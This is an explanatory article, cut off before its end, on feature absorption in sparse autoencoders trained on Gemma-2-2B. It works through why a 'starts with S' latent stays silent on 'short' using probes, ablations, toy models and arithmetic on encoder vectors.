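# How a sparse autoencoder feature can stay silent on inputs that contain the direction it reads

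## Why a feature can stay silent on a word it should recognise

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can name. Its hidden units are called latents. Each latent outputs zero on most inputs and a positive number on a few, in which case it "fires". If nearly every word that makes a latent fire begins with S, researchers label the latent "starts with S" and treat it as a detector for that property.

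In September 2024 a team at LASR Labs, a London research programme in AI safety, showed that such labels can mislead. One "starts with S" latent fired on other S-words but not on "short", although a simple classifier could find the first letter of "short" in the same model activity. The team named this effect feature absorption. The reason for it is fairly intuitive and has to do with the pressure on autoencoders to use few latents at a time, but the mechanism is less obvious. A latent multiplies the model's activity by a fixed set of weights, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. It has no list of words, so this arithmetic must give a different result for "short" than for the other S-words.

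### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer along a channel called the residual stream. This list is the token's activation, and it is also a vector in a space with one dimension per number.

Much work on interpretability starts from the idea, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out at length, that a model represents each concept as a direction in this space. A feature is a concept that the model represents in this way. If features 1, 2 and so on have directions W₁, W₂, … and are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. For the token "short", with the strengths set to one for simplicity, that gives

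a = f_S + f_short + (everything else)

where f_S is the direction common to tokens that start with S and f_short is the direction peculiar to the word "short". "Everything else" is a large remainder, which includes whatever the model has worked out about the context. The claim of linearity covers only this last step of adding up. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text.

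A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that use this to store more features than the networks have dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, the strong presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of several others. This interference stays low as long as most features are absent most of the time. Because of superposition, one can't expect a single number in the activation to stand for "starts with S" and has to find the direction that does.

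This is easy with labels. A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on activations to predict a labelled property. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained such probes to predict first letters, using Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts with a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word, and took the activation at that word. They fitted the probes on 80 per cent of the tokens and kept 20 per cent for testing. The weights of the S-probe give an estimate of f_S. First letters suit this purpose because the correct label for every token in the vocabulary can be read from its spelling.

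### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Labels are exactly what researchers lack for most of what a model represents, and a sparse autoencoder does without them. It consists of two equations:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the activation, f (without a subscript) is the list of all the latents' outputs, and â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a. Each latent has an encoder vector, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector, which is a column of W_dec. The encoder vector determines when the latent fires, through the pre-activation, which is the dot product of the encoder vector and the activation plus the latent's entry in the encoder bias, b_enc. When the latent fires, it adds its decoder vector, multiplied by the latent's output, to the reconstruction.

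The nonlinearity σ converts the pre-activation into the output. The common ReLU function leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. JumpReLU leaves values unchanged only if they exceed a positive threshold, and sets the rest to zero. Training sets this threshold separately for each latent. TopK keeps the K largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.

The autoencoders in the "short" case come from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained them to minimise

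‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₀

‖a − â‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents that fire, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalised. Many other autoencoders instead use an L1 penalty on the sum of the outputs rather than their number. Either way, training favours an accurate copy of the activation that uses few latents. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input, so a low L0 means a sparse autoencoder.

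The smaller Gemma Scope autoencoders have about 16,400 latents, far more than their input has dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues initialised each encoder as the transpose of its decoder but did not tie their weights during training, so a latent's encoder and decoder vectors could end up pointing in different directions.

This objective contains no term for letters or for meaning of any kind. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of an activation will match the one a person would give, with one latent per feature. This has to be tested, and the terminology should let us describe cases where it fails. Earlier papers used "feature" for both the concept in the model and the unit in the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues, like Lieberum and colleagues, call the unit a "latent", which makes it easier to say that a latent fails to track a feature.

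### The latent that skips "short"

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues looked for the latent whose encoder vector was closest in direction to that letter's probe. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple. They then scored these 26 latents as classifiers, on precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tokens that make the latent fire). The latents did worse than the probes in every Gemma Scope autoencoder they examined. In sparser autoencoders, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they seldom fired on wrong words but missed many right ones.

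The main example is an autoencoder at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,400 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has a respectable F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. But even if a latent with that score never fired on a wrong word, it would miss almost a third of the right ones.

On a prompt of words starting with S, latent 6510 fired on every word except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fired on it instead, and that latent responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

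Latent 1085 also carries a little of the missing information. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S-probe (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510, which must refer to latent 6510's usual strength on other S-words, since its output on "short" is zero. The two differences roughly cancel, so the reconstruction contains about the same amount of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed by switching latents off that the model's spelling of "short" depends on this component. The reconstruction therefore loses little or nothing, but the information now comes from a latent whose label gives no hint of it, instead of the one with the obvious label.

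In feature absorption, a latent appears to track a feature but stays silent on some inputs that contain it, while a more specific latent fires and writes the missing direction instead. Chanin and colleagues trace this to a hierarchy between two features. For example, "starts with S" is the parent and "short" the child, because every "short" token starts with S, and so do other tokens. The child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. Their metric counts only cases where the main latent is completely silent, not those where it fires weakly, which they call partial absorption.

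Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, a more familiar effect in which a general latent in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues found a clean example at layer 0 of the same model, where latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". They detected such splits by training probes on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on, and looking for a jump in F1 of more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08.

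Combining the two L-latents gives a complete "starts with L" detector that can be described in one line. Latent 6510 can't be repaired this way, because its exceptions follow no spelling rule and a different latent, mostly about something else, may respond to each one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, describes the outcome as a latent for "B except A", such as an S-latent that works on 95 per cent of S-tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5 per cent.

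Researchers can easily miss this because they usually label a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and those don't include inputs on which it stays silent. Under the LessWrong post that announced the work, one reader suggested that the label was at fault, and that perhaps the latent simply means "starts with E and not 'elephant'" and people describe it carelessly. That is a fair point about the single latent, but it does not help anyone who wants to use it. A reply pointed to circuit analysis, where researchers try to explain a model's behaviour with a short list of latents. With absorption, explaining how the model spells E-words requires the E-latent and also a separate latent for "Europe" and for every other exception.

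### Miller's question and Bloom's answer

The question about mechanism comes from the same discussion. In the comments on *A is for Absorption* at LessWrong, Joseph Miller posted an exchange of messages he had had with Joseph Bloom, who supervised the project and is one of the paper's authors. Miller's example was "snake", but the puzzle is the same for "short". (He also wrote "feature" where the paper has "latent".)

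He understood that the autoencoder incurs a smaller sparsity penalty if one "snake" latent fires in place of a "starts with S" latent and, say, a "reptile" latent. But he did not understand how the S-latent stays silent, and asked, "How does the 'starts with s' feature 'know' not to fire?" The model's representation of "snake" presumably contains the "starts with S" direction, and the latent's input weights presumably read that direction, so the latent should fire on "snake" as it does on other words that start with S.

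Bloom agreed that the direction is there because the linear probe succeeded. He thought absorption reflects how autoencoders obscure the model, not how the model works. He said he didn't know the mechanism, but offered two hypotheses.

Bloom wrote that a linear classifier can easily combine conditions, and that a space with many dimensions may well contain a direction that amounts to "starts with S, and not 'snake', and not 'sun'", with further exceptions as required. Such a direction is possible because "snake" has its own component, separate from the shared "starts with S" component, and the encoder vector can weigh one against the other. Bloom added that difficulty in learning such directions might explain why absorption is not more common, though his intuition was that a large space makes them easy to learn.

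The other hypothesis is that absorption depends on the encoder and decoder being free to differ. With tied weights, each latent's encoder and decoder vectors must be the same, so any exception in what the latent detects would also appear in what it writes, making the reconstruction worse on all the ordinary S-words. With untied weights, the latent can detect "starts with S, except 'snake' and 'sun'" and still write plain "starts with S". Bloom regretted that the project had not got to testing this and suggested a comparison with tied autoencoders as a useful next step. In later experiments, tying the weights removed absorption in the small artificial setting of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, but tied autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show it, according to the follow-up post *Broken Latents*.

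Both hypotheses could be true. The one about directions would explain how a latent could stay silent on "snake" at all, and the one about untied weights would explain how an autoencoder could have such a latent and still perform well. The second explains little unless something like the first is also true.

Bloom also mentioned cases which suggest that what the encoder vector subtracts can be broader than a single token. One latent fired on "assistance" and weakly on "help", and it absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H". First-letter latents also sometimes failed to fire on rare tokens because those tokens translated a common word that had its own latent.

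A later version of the paper draws the S-latent's encoder as "not 'short' and starts with S". This restates Bloom's idea about directions in logical notation, which Chanin and colleagues say they chose to stress the encoder's role as a classifier. The notation accurately describes when the latent fires, but it doesn't identify which numbers in the autoencoder cause this. Later theoretical work has mostly focused on why training leads to absorption, and that question remains open. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says researchers still had only a limited understanding of it, and *HiPACE* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that earlier work cannot predict when absorption is the most efficient way to represent the data.

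Miller's puzzle becomes easier to work on once its assumptions are separate. Write w for the encoder vector of latent 6510, b for its encoder bias and θ for its firing threshold. On "short" its pre-activation is

w · f_S + w · f_short + w · (everything else) + b

and the expectation that the latent will fire rests on five premises:

1. The activation at "short" contains the shared direction f_S, about as strongly as the activations at other S-words do.
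2. The encoder vector of latent 6510 reads that direction, so that w · f_S is positive.
3. Nothing else in the activation at "short" pulls the pre-activation down by much.
4. Given the bias b and the threshold θ, the usual contribution from f_S is enough to make the latent fire.
5. A latent whose pre-activation exceeds its threshold fires, however strongly other latents respond to the same input.

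If all five hold, latent 6510 fires on "short". It does not, so at least one of them is false.

Some of these premises start out more credible than others. The probe supports premise 1 by classifying "short" correctly, but a correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of how strongly the direction is present. Premise 2 is nearly guaranteed, because Chanin and colleagues chose their letter latents by how well the encoder vectors lined up with the probes. The S-words on which the latent does fire give some support to premise 4. Premise 5 depends on the choice of σ and fails under TopK, because a latent can have a high pre-activation and still not be among the top K.

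Premise 3 is the one Miller leaves unstated. Asking why a latent that reads f_S does not fire on a word that contains f_S assumes that the other terms in the sum hardly matter. Bloom's idea about directions amounts to denying this, because w · f_short would be negative and large enough in magnitude to cancel w · f_S. His point about untied weights contradicts none of the five premises.

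## What it means to read a direction and to contain one

Miller's puzzle depends mainly on its first two premises, that the activation at "short" contains the S-direction and that the latent reads it. Both are true in some sense, but each can be read in a weak sense that is compatible with the latent staying silent. How puzzling the silence is depends on which sense the evidence supports.

### Where the latent reads

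In the comments under the post by Chanin and colleagues, Miller placed the direction in the model's token embeddings. A token embedding is the vector that a model looks up for a token before it computes anything, so "short" has the same embedding in every text. Latent 6510 instead reads the activation at layer 3. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero, starting with the first block after the embedding, so a layer-3 activation has passed through four blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position separately.

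Those four blocks may have strengthened the S-direction, weakened it or added a lot else to the activation, so we can't tell from the embedding alone what the latent receives. The activation at "short" also depends on the preceding text, so latent 6510 could in principle be silent on the word in one sentence and fire on it in another.

The probes do not have this problem, because Chanin and colleagues gave the probes and the autoencoders the same activations. These activations do come from the first-letter prompts. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation at a word can reflect the solved examples before it, but not the phrase "has the first letter:" after it.

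### Decoding the direction

"The activation at 'short' contains the S-direction" could mean any of four things:

- The direction is present, with a strength above zero.
- A linear probe can decode it.
- The model uses it to spell the word.
- It is about as strong in "short" as in other S-words.

A feature's silence is puzzling only if the direction it reads is present at about its usual strength. The published evidence mostly concerns whether a direction can be decoded and whether the model uses it.

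As for decoding, the probe classifies "short" correctly. Chanin and colleagues say they evaluated only on the held-out 20 per cent of tokens, including in the autoencoder experiments. If that was also true of the case study, the probe wasn't trained on this token and can't have memorised it.

The probe could be right about "short" even if f_S were faint there. The split is by token, and "short", "Short" and "SHORT" are different tokens, some of which may have been in the training set. Latent 1085 responds to several of these variants, which suggests that they share a direction. The probe adds up weighted components just as a latent does, so it may have learned to use f_short itself as evidence for S. This effect is probably minor, but a correct classification can't rule it out. Chanin and colleagues also note more generally that a probe can find information that the model never uses.

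### Switching off latent 1085

To test whether the model uses the direction, Chanin and colleagues ran ablations, in which they set one latent's output to zero and recorded how the model's answer changed. They first added the autoencoder's error (the activation minus its reconstruction) back to the reconstruction, so that inserting the autoencoder changed nothing by itself. Setting latent 1085 to zero then replaces the activation a at "short" with

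a − g d

where g is the latent's output and d its decoder vector. The rest of the model runs as usual on this altered activation. They scored the answer by taking the logit of the correct letter, which is the model's raw score before it computes probabilities, and subtracting the mean logit of the other 25 letters.

Ablating latent 1085 changed this score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 logits divides the odds of "S" against a typical wrong letter by about 400. Ablating latent 6510 cannot affect the score in this test, because the latent's output on "short" is already zero.

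This does not yet show that the S-direction matters. Latent 1085 presumably writes many things about the word "short", and a model that knows which word it is looking at might work out the first letter from that. So they repeated the ablation after removing the probe direction from the latent. With p for the probe direction, scaled to length one, this experiment subtracts only

g (d − (d · p) p)

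from the activation, and the component along p stays where it was. The large effect disappeared.

The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S-probe. Gemma Scope's decoder vectors have length one, so the part along the probe has length 0.12 and the part perpendicular to it has length √(1 − 0.12²), or about 0.99. The second experiment therefore removed nearly as much, by length, as the first, yet the model's spelling barely got worse. Nearly all of the first experiment's effect on spelling comes from the small part along the probe.

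That is very good evidence of use for this one word, but the evidence is weaker for other words. The absorption metric that Chanin and colleagues applied to hundreds of autoencoders requires a latent whose ablation effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and whose cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025. It does not repeat the step of projecting out the probe direction.

They also tried to change the first letter the model gives for a word. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter, chosen at random, to its average output on words starting with that letter. With the best autoencoders at layers 7 to 9 this worked substantially, but some words switched completely and others not at all. Absorption could explain part of this, because zeroing a latent that is already silent removes nothing, but the experiment doesn't test that.

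The ablations alone don't prove that f_S is present in "short". If the activation contained no f_S and latent 1085 added it to the reconstruction by mistake, the error term would cancel the mistake as long as the latent was on. Switching the latent off would then leave a negative amount of f_S in the activation, which might also spoil the spelling. The probe makes this unlikely, because it reads the original activation and detects S there. Together, the ablations and the probe make it hard to doubt that "short" contains the direction and that the model relies on it.

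### Is the direction weaker in "short"?

None of this measures how strong the direction is. A probe and a latent each compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, and the two cut-offs may differ. Suppose the probe detects f_S at strengths above 0.4, the latent fires only at 0.7 or higher, and f_S has a strength of 0.6 in "short". The probe will correctly detect f_S and the latent will stay silent, even though the encoder contains no exception for "short".

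The reconstruction gives an indirect estimate of how much of the probe direction an activation contains. Each latent adds an amount of that direction equal to its output times the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the probe. Latent 1085 on "short" and latent 6510 on other S-words add roughly equal amounts, because the roughly fivefold differences in output and cosine similarity cancel. Since training pushes the reconstruction towards the activation, the activation for "short" probably doesn't contain far less of the probe direction than the activations for other S-words.

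I would take this as evidence against a large shortfall, but not against a modest one.

Both ratios are round figures. Other active latents and the error term also have components along the probe, and training minimises the total error rather than the error along the probe.

The direct measurement would be to compare the projection a · p for "short" with its value for other S-words. Chanin and colleagues use this projection in an appendix, as part of an alternative to their ablation-based metric, but don't report it for "short" alongside the words on which latent 6510 fires. *SAEBench* computes it for every test word and compares it with what the letter latents write. But the published score is the share of the written S-direction that comes from absorbing latents, averaged over words, and a · p cancels out of that share. Both metrics restrict the search for exceptions to words that the probe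 classifies correctly. This excludes words with hardly any f_S, but not words with somewhat less than usual.

A somewhat weaker parent feature can silence a latent that would otherwise fire faintly, as one case in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows. The parent's strength varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the child feature occurred only with the parent. When both were present, the parent's latent had an output of 0.20 at a parent strength of 1.00, 0.10 at 0.90, and zero at 0.75.

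But the same latent had an output of 1.14 when the parent was present alone at strength 1.00. Judging by the figures of 0.20 and 0.10, the output falls by about one unit per unit of parent strength, so the parent alone at 0.75 would still give about 0.89. The weaker parent silenced the latent only because the child's presence had already removed most of its output. If "short" works the same way, differences in strength would determine whether latent 6510 is silent or fires weakly in a given context, but something else would explain why it is close to silent in the first place.

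### How normalisation can shrink a component

A direction can also become weaker without anything being subtracted from it. Suppose that an activation contains f_S with strength s, plus other material of length r at right angles to it. Rescaling the activation to length one changes the strength of f_S to

s / √(s² + r²)

With s = 1, this is about 0.45 when r is 2 and about 0.24 when r is 4. If a common word like "short" has an unusually large component of its own, rescaling would leave it with less f_S than other S-words, even though it started with the same amount.

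This can't happen at the input of latent 6510, because Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by the same fixed number during training, which preserves their relative strengths. They chose the number to make the mean squared length of the activations one, and afterwards rescaled the autoencoder's parameters to account for it. *SAEBench* did the same for the autoencoders it trained.

The shortfall could arise earlier, inside the language model. Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by its own size, at the start and end of every attention and MLP block. If a block adds to the S-direction in proportion to how much of that direction it receives, it will add less for a word whose other components are large. The shortfall would then already be in the residual stream at layer 3, and we could detect it by measuring a · p.

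### What reading a direction leaves open

A latent's weights read f_S if w · f_S is positive, where w is the encoder vector. This is a single condition on a vector with as many free numbers as the activation has dimensions, so it does not determine w · f_short or the weight on any other direction.

Latent 6510 has the encoder vector closest in direction to the S-probe, but the cosine similarity between the two need not be close to one. The latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the probe, judging by the comparison with latent 1085. If the encoder vector's similarity is about the same, its component at right angles to the probe is about 0.8 times the vector's length, which is larger than its component along the probe, at about 0.6 times.

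Some of this is normal even for a latent with no exceptions. Suppose two features have unit directions that overlap slightly, with f₁ · f₂ = 0.1. A latent with w = f₁ responds a little to the second feature, by 0.1 per unit. A latent with w = f₁ − 0.1 f₂ doesn't respond to it at all, and still responds to the first with a weight of 0.99. So in superposition, the best detector for a direction is usually not the direction itself. The toy-model post has an example with ten features in nine dimensions, with pairwise cosine similarities of about ±0.1. The need to cancel interference from the eight unrelated features strongly shaped the encoder vector of the parent's latent.

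Whether an encoder vector has an exception for "short" depends on how its differences from f_S add up on that word, so merely differing from f_S is not evidence of one.

### Where two S-words can differ

Write s for the strength of f_S in an activation and x_j for the strength of each other feature f_j. The pre-activation of latent 6510 is

h = s (w · f_S) + Σ_j x_j (w · f_j) + b

and the latent fires if h exceeds θ. Anything in the activation that doesn't correspond to a feature can go into the sum as one more component. Lieberum and colleagues also subtracted the decoder bias from each activation during training, but that shifts h by the same amount on every input, so it can go into b.

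Now compare "short" with an ordinary S-word on which the latent fires, and mark the ordinary word's values with a prime. The difference between the two pre-activations is

h′ − h = (s′ − s)(w · f_S) + Σ_j (x′_j − x_j)(w · f_j)

The bias cancels because it is the same for both words. A fixed threshold is also the same for both, so these constants can't by themselves distinguish "short" from the other word, though they determine how large a difference it takes to silence the latent.

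Only three differences between the words can therefore affect whether the latent fires: the strength of the shared component, the contribution of all the other components, and the cut-off, if it depends on the input. If two activations agree on all three, the latent fires on both or on neither. The table shows each possibility with invented numbers. The cut-off there is the value that the sum of the two contributions must exceed for the latent to fire.

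| Input | From f_S | From everything else | Cut-off | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary S-word | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| "short", weaker shared component | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| "short", different other components | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.5 | No |
| "short", higher cut-off | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | No |

Whether a latent's cut-off can vary depends on the nonlinearity. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* describes an encoder as projecting its pre-activations onto a set of allowed outputs. With ReLU, the allowed outputs are all lists of non-negative numbers, and the projection treats each latent separately. With TopK, a latent's cut-off depends on how strongly the other latents respond. Latent 6510 has a constant JumpReLU cut-off, so competition between latents can't explain its silence.

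The other components can keep the latent below its cut-off in several ways. "Short" may contain a component on which the latent has a negative weight, and f_short is the obvious candidate. It may also lack a component that ordinary S-words have and on which the latent has a positive weight. If the latent reaches its cut-off only when f_S occurs with another property common among S-words, it would stay silent on any S-word without that property, even if none of its weights were specific to "short". Or many small overlaps may add up to a negative number on this word. The silence would then probably come and go with the context, because much of the overlap comes from the rest of the text.

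Telling these apart requires dividing the activation into components, and when there are more features than dimensions, there is more than one way to do that. A cruder division avoids the problem:

w · a = (a · p)(w · p) + w · (a − (a · p) p)

The first term is the probe direction's contribution to the latent, and the second is the contribution of everything at right angles to that direction. This split is exact whether or not the model represents concepts as directions, and anyone with the public weights can compute both terms. If "short" has an ordinary first term and a low second term, the cause lies in the other components. However, if f_short points slightly against p, it will lower the first term, and a word-specific effect will look like a weak S-direction.

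## Negative weights on what is peculiar to the exception

The simplest way for another component to silence the S-latent is for the latent to have a negative weight on f_short. Suppose that all feature directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, that every feature has strength one, and that the latent has no bias and a firing threshold of zero. Give it the encoder vector

w = f_S − f_short

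The activation at "sand" is f_S + f_sand, so the pre-activation there is

w · (f_S + f_sand) = 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1

The 1 is f_S · f_S, and the zeros are products of perpendicular directions. At "short" the pre-activation is

w · (f_S + f_short) = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

The last product is now f_short · f_short, which cancels the contribution of f_S, so the latent stays silent on "short" but still fires on "sand". The negative weight doesn't affect other words because their inputs don't contain f_short.

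This would answer Miller's question about how the latent "knows". The S-latent does not depend on latent 1085, because both latents read the same activation, and the f_short in it raises latent 1085's pre-activation and lowers the S-latent's. If this is the mechanism, setting latent 1085 to zero by hand would leave latent 6510 silent, because the input to latent 6510 would not change.

### A toy autoencoder with one exception

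Chanin and colleagues showed that training can produce such an encoder vector without anyone designing it. They trained a small autoencoder on artificial activations, so they knew which features each one contained. The four features had random but mutually perpendicular directions of length one in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred in 25 per cent of the inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5 per cent each, always with strength 1. Each input was the sum of the directions of its features. The autoencoder had four latents, enough for one per feature, and an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.00003. They trained it on 100 million inputs.

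When the four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them, and each latent read and wrote one feature. Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, allowing feature 1 to occur only with feature 0. Feature 1 still occurred in 5 per cent of all inputs, so it was present in one in five of those that contained feature 0. Feature 0 now stands for "starts with S" and feature 1 for "short".

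With this change, the encoder vector of the parent's latent gained a negative component along the child's direction, so the latent fired only when the parent occurred without the child. Its decoder vector still pointed along the parent's direction alone. The child's latent still read only the child's direction, but it now wrote the sum of both directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 still matched only their own features. In the team's blog post version of this experiment, the parent's latent had an output of 0.99 when the parent occurred alone. When both occurred, its output was zero and the output of the child's latent was 1.42, which is about √2, the length of the sum of the two directions.

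This small experiment rules out most other explanations by design. The parent always has strength 1, so its direction can't be weaker when the child is present. The directions are perpendicular, so they don't overlap. The latents don't compete, and the bias is the same for every input. An input with both features differs from one with the parent alone only in the child's direction, so a latent that fires on the parent alone can be silent on both together only if its weight on the child's direction is negative. The experiment shows only that training can produce this solution with four features and one exception, not that latent 6510 works the same way.

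*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by a separate group, reports the same silence in a larger hierarchy. A standard autoencoder trained on artificial data, in which each parent feature had several children, learned a parent latent that did not fire when its children fired. So one latent can have several exceptions. The paper's comparison with the true features uses decoder vectors and doesn't show how the encoder produces these exceptions.

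The blog post also tested whether the exception survives superposition, using the ten features in nine dimensions mentioned earlier. Feature 0 occurred in 25 per cent of the inputs and the other nine in 5 per cent each, and the team raised the L1 coefficient to 0.03. Ten directions in nine dimensions are always linearly dependent, so a latent can't have ten freely chosen weights. The parent's encoder vector nevertheless had a clear negative component along the child. It helps that a latent's weights on the features it should ignore don't have to be exactly zero. If such a weight is slightly negative, ReLU still outputs zero when that feature occurs alone.

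### When the latent fires weakly

The cancellation does not have to be complete. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues describe a range of solutions with a number δ between 0 and 1. In the notation of the running example, the S-latent's encoder vector and the decoder vector of the latent for "short" are

w = f_S − δ f_short

d_short = f_short + δ f_S

On "short", the S-latent has an output of 1 − δ and the other latent has an output of 1. Together they write

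(1 − δ) f_S + f_short + δ f_S = f_S + f_short

which is correct for every δ. The encoder of one latent subtracts exactly as much as the decoder of the other adds. With δ = 0 both latents are clean, and with δ = 1 the S-latent is silent on "short". The sparsity penalty pushes δ towards 1.

Absorption is partial when something limits δ, such as variation in the parent's strength. Chanin and colleagues tested this case in both the paper and the blog post. The table shows the paper's outputs, which differ slightly from the blog post's. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the parent's strength minus 0.78 times the child's, the pre-activation expected if δ were 0.78.

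| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Output of parent's latent | Output of child's latent | Expected pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 | −0.03 |

A single subtraction accounts for all four outputs of the parent's latent, and the same δ accounts for the output of the child's latent. If the child latent's decoder vector has length one, the latent must output √(1 + 0.78²), or 1.27, to write the child at full strength along with 0.78 of the parent.

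The remaining 0.22 is a correction. An absorbing latent writes the two directions in a fixed proportion, so it can't match a parent whose strength varies, and the parent's latent makes up the difference. At a parent strength of 0.75, the absorbing latent writes slightly too much of the parent, and the parent's latent stays at zero because its output can't be negative. One of the researchers had suggested this kind of correction in the LessWrong discussion before the team ran the toy experiments. A "snake" latent might write 80 per cent snake and 20 per cent "starts with S" when the activation contains 75 and 25, and a weakly firing S-latent could then make up the difference.

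How often the parent's latent is completely silent on exceptions depends on how much the parent's strength varies. The paper gives a variance of 0.1, but the blog post gives a standard deviation of 0.1. If the blog post is right, a strength below 0.78 is more than two standard deviations from the average, and the parent's latent would fire weakly on nearly every exception. The subtraction also implies that the parent's latent should fire more strongly when the child is weaker, which neither version tested. For a child at half strength, the expected output would be 1 − 0.39, or 0.61.

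Chanin and colleagues saw weak firing in language models too. The main latent sometimes fired weakly on a word while a more specific latent also fired, and both affected the model's spelling. The researchers also describe a looser version of their metric that would count such cases by letting the main latents contribute up to a chosen share of the probe direction in the activation.

These weak outputs are good evidence for subtraction in the toy setting, because the latent's output falls by 0.1 when the parent's strength falls by 0.1. That wouldn't happen if something switched the latent off whenever the child was present.

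### A child that sometimes occurs alone

In many real pairs of features, unlike "short" and "starts with S", the child can occur without its parent. Chanin and colleagues therefore let this happen in 5 per cent of cases, with all strengths back at exactly 1. The parent's latent then output 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when only the parent was, so δ was only about 0.33.

The reason is that absorption now causes errors. When the child occurred alone, its latent still fired, with an output of 0.95. With a δ of 0.33, that adds about 0.3 of the parent's direction to the reconstruction, although the input contains none of it. This error grows with the absorbed share.

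A stronger sparsity penalty can silence a parent's latent that would otherwise only be weakened. In the blog post's version, the parent's latent had an output of 0.61 when both features were present. The team then trained a new autoencoder with an L1 coefficient four times as large, and the latent was completely silent when both were present. When the child occurred alone, the child's latent had an output of 0.70, which would reconstruct about half of the child and add the same amount of the absent parent.

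### How many exceptions fit into one encoder vector

The toy encoder has one exception, while latent 6510 misses many S-words. Suppose there are n exceptions, each with its own direction, and that these directions are perpendicular to each other and to f_S. The encoder vector

w = f_S − f₁ − f₂ − … − f_n

gives 1 on ordinary S-words and 0 on every exception. This works for any n that leaves room for the perpendicular directions. But w has length √(1 + n), and its dot product with f_S is still 1, so its cosine similarity with f_S is 1/√(1 + n). That is 0.71 for one exception, 0.5 for three and 0.33 for eight. These figures are arithmetic and not measurements.

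The latent still responds to f_S as strongly as before, but the added weights make it more sensitive to everything else in the activation. If the rest of the text contributes roughly random noise, equally large in every direction, the noise in the pre-activation grows in proportion to the length of w. With eight exceptions, this noise is three times as large as with none, so the latent will more often fire on the wrong word or miss a right one.

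This looks like a serious problem for the explanation. If the encoder vector of latent 6510 has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the S-probe, as its decoder vector does, it would have room for fewer than two exceptions (1/0.6² − 1 is about 1.8).

However, the calculation assumes an exception's own component is as strong as f_S. If f_short is x times as strong as f_S in the activation, a weight of −1/x is enough to cancel f_S, and the cosine similarity becomes 1/√(1 + n/x²). Latent 1085 gives a rough idea of x, because it writes about eight times as much at right angles to the S-probe as along it. The table compares the two cases.

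| Number of exceptions | Cosine with f_S if x = 1 | Cosine with f_S if x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

At x = 8, an encoder vector could hold dozens of exceptions, perhaps about a hundred, and still have a similarity of 0.6. The true x is probably lower, because some of what latent 1085 writes is likely to be common to many words and so can't single out "short". A thousand separate exceptions would be hard to fit even at x = 8. If latent 6510 misses that many words, some of them probably share a negative weight or keep it silent for another reason.

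### What linear separability adds

So far, the exceptions have had conveniently perpendicular directions. More generally, Thomas Cover's counting theorem from the 1960s shows how often a linear classifier can impose an arbitrary division on a set of points. Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

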